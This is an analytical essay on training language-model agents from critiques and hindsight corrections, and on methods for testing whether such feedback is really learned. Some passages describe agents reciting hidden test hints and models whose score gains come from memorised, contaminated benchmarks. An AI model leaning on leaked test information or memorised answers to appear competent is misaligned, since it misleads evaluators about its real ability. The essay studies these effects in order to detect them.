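A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, and any mistake is fatal, it succeeds about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. Most steps in a failed attempt may therefore be right, but GRPO lowers the probability of all of them.

A critique of the whole attempt does not necessarily solve this. Suppose a coding agent works for 80 turns and the critique is "The login page now rejects valid users". The agent may have misread a file on turn 12, or understood the code and made a bad edit on turn 60. The critique describes the result of the mistake, and someone still has to trace that result back to the action that caused it.

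One solution is to write a separate comment for each turn that needs one. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a reflector writes a diagnosis and a corrected action for individual turns. A teacher gets these along with the final result and rescores the agent's action at that turn. The student gets only what was available at the time. The loss excludes turns with no diagnosis.

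This puts the correction in the right place, but the student may still have had no way of knowing to make it. A diagnosis written with hindsight might recommend the correct file among hundreds, even though nothing the student had read by then pointed to it.

### Software agents that recite their hints

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns a failed coding agent to an earlier point and lets it continue from there. The program saves the agent's files and context after every turn. When an attempt fails, the same model reads the record and the test results, chooses a turn to go back to and suggests a correction. The program then restores the files and context from that turn, so the agent keeps the work it did before then.

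The simplest way to pass on the correction is to add it to the restored context as a hint message. But the agents often recited the hint in later turns, quoted test names and expected values from it, or used it to justify what they did. For example, if the hint was "The test expects error code 403", the agent might write "I'll return 403, as the hint says" ten turns later. If the program deletes the hint before training, that sentence remains without the message it refers to. The model would then learn to act on a message it cannot see, which leads directly to leakage.

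*SPROUT* addresses this by writing the correction as the agent's own next turn. This *starting turn* contains brief reasoning and one or more commands, which the program runs to get real results. It must follow naturally from the work so far and may not mention hidden tests or other attempts. During training, the model that writes it sees the earlier turns and a suggested direction but not the test results. A judge rejects turns that break these rules. The starting turn then stays in the training record as an ordinary action.

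The model that analyses the failure has instructions for the harder problem of what the agent could have known. It must translate evidence from hidden tests into a relationship in the code and, when the cause is uncertain, suggest a check the agent could make itself. In the jacket task, this would mean replacing "Delivery costs 12 dollars" with a turn that opens the delivery page.

But a correction can sound natural and still depend on hidden information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing the review from the training context does not remove its influence on the attempt. The importance ratio in their update does not correct for it either. If a starting turn opens the one file that matters and gives a plausible reason, the model may learn to guess confidently from an example that was right because of the test results.

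The starting turns greatly affected the search for solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of 113 long coding tasks in single attempts and 85.8% with the full method. It solved 49.6% when it returned to an earlier turn without a written correction, and 53.1% when the correction was based only on a pass or fail verdict. These last two versions also made about half as many new attempts as the full method, which may account for some of the difference.

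Those scores all come from agents that could use feedback from the tests. Liu and colleagues also used the method to train a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, on its own attempts at 2,115 tasks from another collection. They then tested it without that help:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
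| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| *SPROUT* | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, while *SPROUT* improved it on all three. Its gain over the untrained model is only about four tasks on DeepSWE but much larger on Terminal-Bench.

Some of the improvement may come from better credit assignment. When at least one of two initial attempts succeeds, the program makes several new attempts from a chosen turn in each, without a correction, and trains the model only on what happened after that turn. It uses starting turns only when both initial attempts fail. The experiment shows that the whole method works, but it doesn't include a model trained with ordinary hints, so it can't show how much it helped to write corrections in the agent's voice.

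### Critics that fall behind

As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes, so a critic that keeps giving the same advice becomes stale. For example, "Filter by price first" helps an agent that ignores prices, but stops helping once the agent always sets the filter and forgets the delivery charge instead.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, looked for this change by collecting failures from early, middle and late in training. They had another model describe the cause of each failure, then plotted the descriptions so that similar ones appeared close together. The main clusters moved considerably during training on shopping and search tasks, but overlapped more on household and science tasks because some errors persisted.

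Their method, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the agent. The critic writes eight critiques of an attempt, and the agent makes one revision with each. If the score rises from s₁ to s₂, the critic's reward is

ln((1.1 − s₁) / (1.1 − s₂)).

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.75 earns about 0.54, and one from 0.75 to 1 earns about 1.25. The critic therefore has a reason to look for the small mistakes that remain once the agent is nearly right. Li and colleagues compared ECHO with a version whose critic never changed, using a 4-billion-parameter model:

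| Task | GRPO | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Search | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

On the science tasks, training with a frozen critic gave scores over 10 points lower than training without a critic. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar drop on those tasks, from 81.24 to 72.19, but it scored higher on the household tasks with the frozen critic than with GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that in complicated environments the agent follows irrelevant advice and its errors then multiply.

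The frozen critic had no training, so it may have been poor from the start, and the final scores alone cannot show that it became stale. The shopping results over time are better evidence, since the version with the frozen critic looked strong early on and fell behind later. A more direct test would be to freeze a trained critic halfway through and see whether its advice stopped helping. It is also unclear from the main results whether the agents still had a critic when they were tested, so those results are better evidence about how to train critics than about what the agents had internalised.

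Using the same weights for the agent and its critic does not fully prevent the problem. In one version of RetroAgent, the model wrote reflections but was not trained to reflect. As it got better at shopping, its judgements of its own attempts became steadily less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues also rewarded it for correctly judging whether each attempt had succeeded, its accuracy dipped slightly and then recovered.

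## How to tell whether the feedback has been learned

Lin and colleagues write that an agent's renewed failure without the critique indicates that it has not internalised the critique's guidance. This is trivially true of a model that nobody has retrained. For a trained model, it is the conclusion of an argument:

1. The agent succeeds with the critique.
2. After training, it still fails without the critique about as often as before.
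3. If it had learned what the critique taught, it would fail less often.
4. So it has not internalised the feedback.

Success with the critique has to be checked with the same controls used for an unchanged model. If the agent succeeds no more often with a critique than on a blind retry, the critique may have contained nothing to learn. The other two premises can also be false.

### How many attempts a re-test needs

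Suppose the jacket agent succeeded 20% of the time unaided before training, and that learning the lesson would raise this to 60%. A single failure after training has a probability of 0.8 if the agent learned nothing and 0.4 if it learned the lesson, so it favours "learned nothing" by only two to one. If the agent instead makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 4, the ratio is

(0.2/0.6)⁴ × (0.8/0.4)¹⁶ ≈ 809.

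That is strong evidence against a rise to 60%. But for a rise to 30%, the same 20 attempts give

(0.2/0.3)⁴ × (0.8/0.7)¹⁶ ≈ 1.7,

which is almost no evidence at all. An experiment would need about 290 attempts before training and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%.

Learning is harder to detect when successes are rare. Light and colleagues used ROFT, their method of training on a model's own accounts of its attempts, on single programming tasks that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts. Later attempts could not see those accounts, so anything learned had to be in the weights. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. At these rates, another 64 attempts would all fail 32% and 12% of the time, so repeating the original test could easily show no improvement. The model may also have improved little, since a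 model with a true success rate of 4.6% would still fail 64 times in a row about 5% of the time. A third task gives better evidence of learning, because the model started with 2 successes in 64 attempts and reached a success rate of about 12%.

Whether learning shows up in the agent's behavior also depends on how the program picks tokens. If the probability of setting the price filter is 0.20 before training and 0.45 after, but the probability of opening the top result is still 0.50, a program that always takes the most probable action will keep opening the top result.

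### Learning that the success rate misses

An agent can learn part of a correction and still fail. The jacket agent, for example, might learn to filter by price but not to check the delivery charge, and so still go over the limit.

A model can learn part of an answer without any change in its success rate. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a student model invented facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with answers from 4 to 32 tokens long. A teacher that could see the fact scored the student's own answers. The student began to get the shortest answers right first and the longest ones last, probably because the teacher's scores for the end of an answer are of little use until the student can write the beginning. Halfway through training, a student might know half of a long answer and still score zero, but the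 probabilities of the individual tokens would reveal what it had learned.

Training can also teach the lesson and damage something else, leaving the success rate where it was.

Some critiques contain facts that no policy could infer from the request, such as which cut of jacket a customer wants. Without the critique, the agent can fail because the request omits that information. The agent may have learned to ask about the cut, but a test that counts only correct purchases made without a question would score asking as a failure.

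The renewed failure therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that training did not raise success without critique on these queries by more than the test could detect.

### Higher scores and smaller gaps

The converse argument, that the agent must have learned the feedback if it now does better without critiques, is no safer. Here are four invented agents that all start with a success rate of 20% unaided and 80% with a critique:

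| What training did | Without critique | With critique | Critique gap (points) | New queries, without critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the lesson | 20% → 65% | 80% → 85% | 60 → 20 | 20% → 60% |
| Made the agent memorise the training queries | 20% → 65% | 80% → 85% | 60 → 20 | 20% → 20% |
| Improved only its use of critiques | 20% → 20% | 80% → 95% | 60 → 75 | 20% → 20% |
| Made it worse at using critiques | 20% → 20% | 80% → 40% | 60 → 20 | 20% → 20% |

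Three of the agents end with a gap of 20 points, but only one of them has learned the lesson. The last agent's gap shrank because its performance got worse, so a paper that reports only the gap leaves out the most important number. Only a test on new queries can distinguish the agent that memorised its queries from the successful one.

Testing on new queries cannot show whether a model improved because of what the feedback taught or because of extra practice. In the study of reference solutions by Zhang and colleagues, a teacher given the answer to the wrong problem still produced much of the gain. Its students improved by an average of 4.1 percentage points on three outside exams, compared with 3.7 when the teacher had the right answer, a difference well within the margin of error. On the original set of problems, the largest gains were on those that the untrained model never solved in four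 attempts at answering directly. The untrained model solved these same problems 62% of the time when allowed to reason at length, so training seems to have made an existing ability more reliable.

Even random rewards can raise a model's score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these gains in Qwen models mainly to memorised benchmark problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the follow-up test on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced sustained gains but random or incorrect ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, the model that Lin and colleagues trained with ICRL. ICRL scored 94.0 on MATH500, compared with 91.0 for GRPO. Because MATH500 is one of the contaminated benchmarks, I would give more weight to ICRL's gains on shopping tasks.

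Leakage may also help by luck. Suppose the trained agent begins every session with "As the comment says, I should filter by price", although nobody has commented. This works as long as every test request has a price limit. If a customer asks for the warmest jacket at any price, the agent still filters by price and hides the warmest ones. A good test set should include some queries where the usual advice is wrong.

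### Five tests, from the same query to later retention

A developer can find out how far an improvement extends by moving the test further from the training query:

| Test | Example | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same query | "A waterproof jacket under 80 dollars" | The weights retain something useful for this query |
| Reworded query | "I have 80 dollars for a raincoat" | The agent does not depend on the exact words |
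| New query, same kind of error | "A tent under 150 dollars" | The agent has learned to respect price limits |
| Other tasks | Booking a hotel, answering exam questions | The lesson carries over, or at least did no damage |
| Later retention | Any of these after more training | Later updates have not erased the lesson |

For the first test, Hao and colleagues compare the student's improvement with how much the extra context improved its teacher. The first agent in the invented table gained 45 of the 60 points that the critique originally added, so it retained 75% of the benefit. Hao and colleagues found that students retained much less when they began with low accuracy and the teacher only scored their own attempts. On problems the model had failed 128 times, training on attempts written by the teacher worked far better, both on the training problems and on 100 others that were not used in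 training.

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 programming problems in several ways. They tested it on the original problems, the same problems in C++ instead of Python, the same problems retold with a different story, different problems from the same family of algorithms, and different problems chosen without regard to family. In one retelling, a maze with cells that turn to lava became a railway with segments that close for maintenance.

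To compare methods fairly, they picked the point in each training run where the model solved about 60% of the original problems:

| Training | Steps | Original | In C++ | Retold | Same family | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 900 | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| Self-distillation | 60 | 61% | 51% | 40% | 13% | 16% |
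| GRPO | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| GRPO with pseudocode hints | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |
| GRPO with the key idea as a hint | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |

Training a model to imitate reference solutions raised its success by 35 points on the original problems but by only 2 on the retold ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise the story. According to a model that labelled the failed programs, the training reduced the number using the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62 on the original problems, but only from 177 to 172 on the retold ones.

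Hints let GRPO reach 60% on the original problems in less than half the steps, but the resulting models scored about 10 points lower than ordinary GRPO on new problems from the same family. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that hints speed up learning of the training examples but make it transfer less. Part of the gap comes from comparing the models at equal success on the original problems, which gave ordinary GRPO far more training. After 60 steps, ordinary GRPO had reached only 41% on the original problems, and it scored 24% on the same-family problems and 29% on the unpaired ones, almost the same as the key-idea version. After about twice as many steps, the key-idea version was behind on the same-family problems (21% against 33%) and level on the unpaired ones (both 30%). With 64 problems in each set, I would trust the same-family result more than the general claim about distant transfer.

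### High training scores without a matching gain elsewhere

Two of the tests also come apart in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues on very hard mathematics problems. These are the unaided results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| POPE | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| BREAD | 4.7% | 22.7% |
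| PrefixRL | 4.5% | 23.4% |
| Guidance with correction | 1.3% | 25.2% |

The training problems were much harder, so only comparisons within a column are useful. POPE solved almost five times as many training problems as the corrected method, but did slightly worse on new ones. Someone who re-tested only the training problems would conclude that the corrected method had taught the model almost nothing.

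Each row is a single run, so the 1.2-point difference on new problems could easily be chance. The largest model, with three runs per method, gives some support for the same pattern, because POPE again had a large lead on the training problems but none on the new ones. POPE solved 6.8% of the training problems and 30.3% of the new ones, while a version of the corrected method that adjusted its guidance during training solved 2.5% and 30.8%.

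A model can score better on new problems by becoming more reliable, without being able to solve problems it never could before. This is how the corrected 3-billion-parameter model improved in single attempts. With 16 attempts at each new problem, it solved 45.8% at least once, and the untrained model solved 45.9%.

### Damage to other tasks, and forgetting

Tests on unrelated tasks can reveal losses in ability that don't show up on the target task. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), SDPO training on an agent's observations lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam, from 34.4 to 31.0. A method that also trained the model to predict the environment's feedback left the score at 34.5.

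A model's weights change only when it is trained, so a retention test is informative only if the model has had more training between tests. More training on the same tasks can be enough to cause a decline. When Light and colleagues continued GRPO from update 40 to update 90, the model's training reward kept rising while its score on 500 held-out programming tasks fell from 48% to 46%. That is a difference of only ten tasks and may be noise, but if the decline was real, the training reward did not reveal it.

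### Did the critiques cause the improvement?

A model can pass all five tests because it had more practice. To find out whether the critiques mattered, researchers need to train other copies of the model in the same way but with different feedback.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compared how an unchanged model revised its writing under four conditions: with no critique, with the same generic critique for every text, with critiques shuffled between texts, and with the right critique for each text. Researchers could train a model under each of these conditions and then test all four models without critiques. If unaided success rose from 20% to 50% after training with the right critiques, but only to 38% after training with shuffled ones, matching each critique to its attempt would account for 12 points of the 30-point gain.

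*LARC* (2026) adds another check. It trains small components attached to a frozen model, using either real feedback or feedback shuffled between candidate programs, then tests the model both with the trained components and after resetting them. The effect of real feedback is

(real, kept − real, reset) − (shuffled, kept − shuffled, reset),

where each term is a success rate (*LARC* uses losses, with the signs reversed). The reset confirms that the improvement is stored in the components and not left over somewhere else in the program.

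Shuffling works less well when the critiques all give similar advice. "Filter by price first" is equally good advice for a jacket and a tent, so an agent could learn it from shuffled critiques, and the control would hide the benefit of the real ones. Shuffled critiques can also mislead the agent and make the real ones look better than they are. Including a copy trained with no critiques helps to detect this, since the shuffled copy should perform worse than that copy if its critiques are harmful.

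Another option is to give a clone the same practice without the feedback. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that received rewards for their answers with clones that trained on the same answers in the same order, without the rewards. The clones gained 3.35 points over reference copies and the rewarded models gained 3.81, so practice on those answers could account for most of the benefit. To measure practice alone when the feedback is a critique, the clone must imitate attempts written without one, because imitating attempts written after a critique would let it learn from the critique indirectly.

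### ICRL's rising token weights

During training on the household tasks, ICRL's token weights, which are low for tokens that depend on the critique, started below 1 and rose steadily. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the solver was beginning to internalise the corrections.

The weight would rise for that reason, but it would also rise if the critiques stopped influencing the solver. Take the original jacket probabilities, with the filter at 0.20 unaided and 0.90 with the critique. Using ICRL's cap of 2, the average weight of tokens sampled with the critique is

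0.05 × 2 + 0.90 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.40.

If training raises the filter's unaided probability to 0.80 and lowers the top result's to 0.12, the average rises to about 0.98. If training instead makes the agent ignore the critique, the two policies become identical and the average rises to exactly 1, even though the agent still sets the filter only 20% of the time.

Without the cap, the average is even less informative. The sampling probabilities cancel, so with enough samples the average is 1 throughout training, whatever the agent has learned. A measured average can stay below 1 because a finite sample may miss the rare tokens with very large weights.

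Other results make it unlikely that ICRL's solver began to ignore its critic. During the same run, the solver's reward rose from about 40% to over 90%, and the critic's rose from about 26% to 60%. But a better solver would also succeed more often when retrying without a critique, which would raise the critic's reward even if the critiques were no better. The critic also changed throughout the run and commented only on the failures that remained, so the early and late weights apply to different critiques of different attempts.

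A more informative test would be to save some successful revisions from early in training and track the probability of the same tokens without the critique. Light and colleagues did something similar with recorded attempts by their untrained model. They had GPT-6 Astra label each turn as correct or incorrect, then checked which turns became more probable after ten updates. Their method made 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect ones more probable, compared with 44% and 45% for GRPO. Because the attempts stayed fixed, changes in the feedback could not have caused the difference. But a more probable correct step is only a sign of learning, and the agent still has to complete the task unaided.

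### Testing without the reviewer

An agent's good results with a reviewer do not show how it will act without one. In *LatentGym* (2026), a set of environments for testing whether agents learn from one task to the next, agents trained with full information had an advantage when they also had it in the test. But agents trained with standard feedback did better across the different test conditions, because they coped better when the feedback changed. A developer who tested only with full information could have chosen the agent that did worse across those conditions. Although the experiment involved feedback on tasks, not a person checking for harmful actions, developers should likewise test an agent without a reviewer before removing the reviewer, somewhere the agent's mistakes can do no harm.
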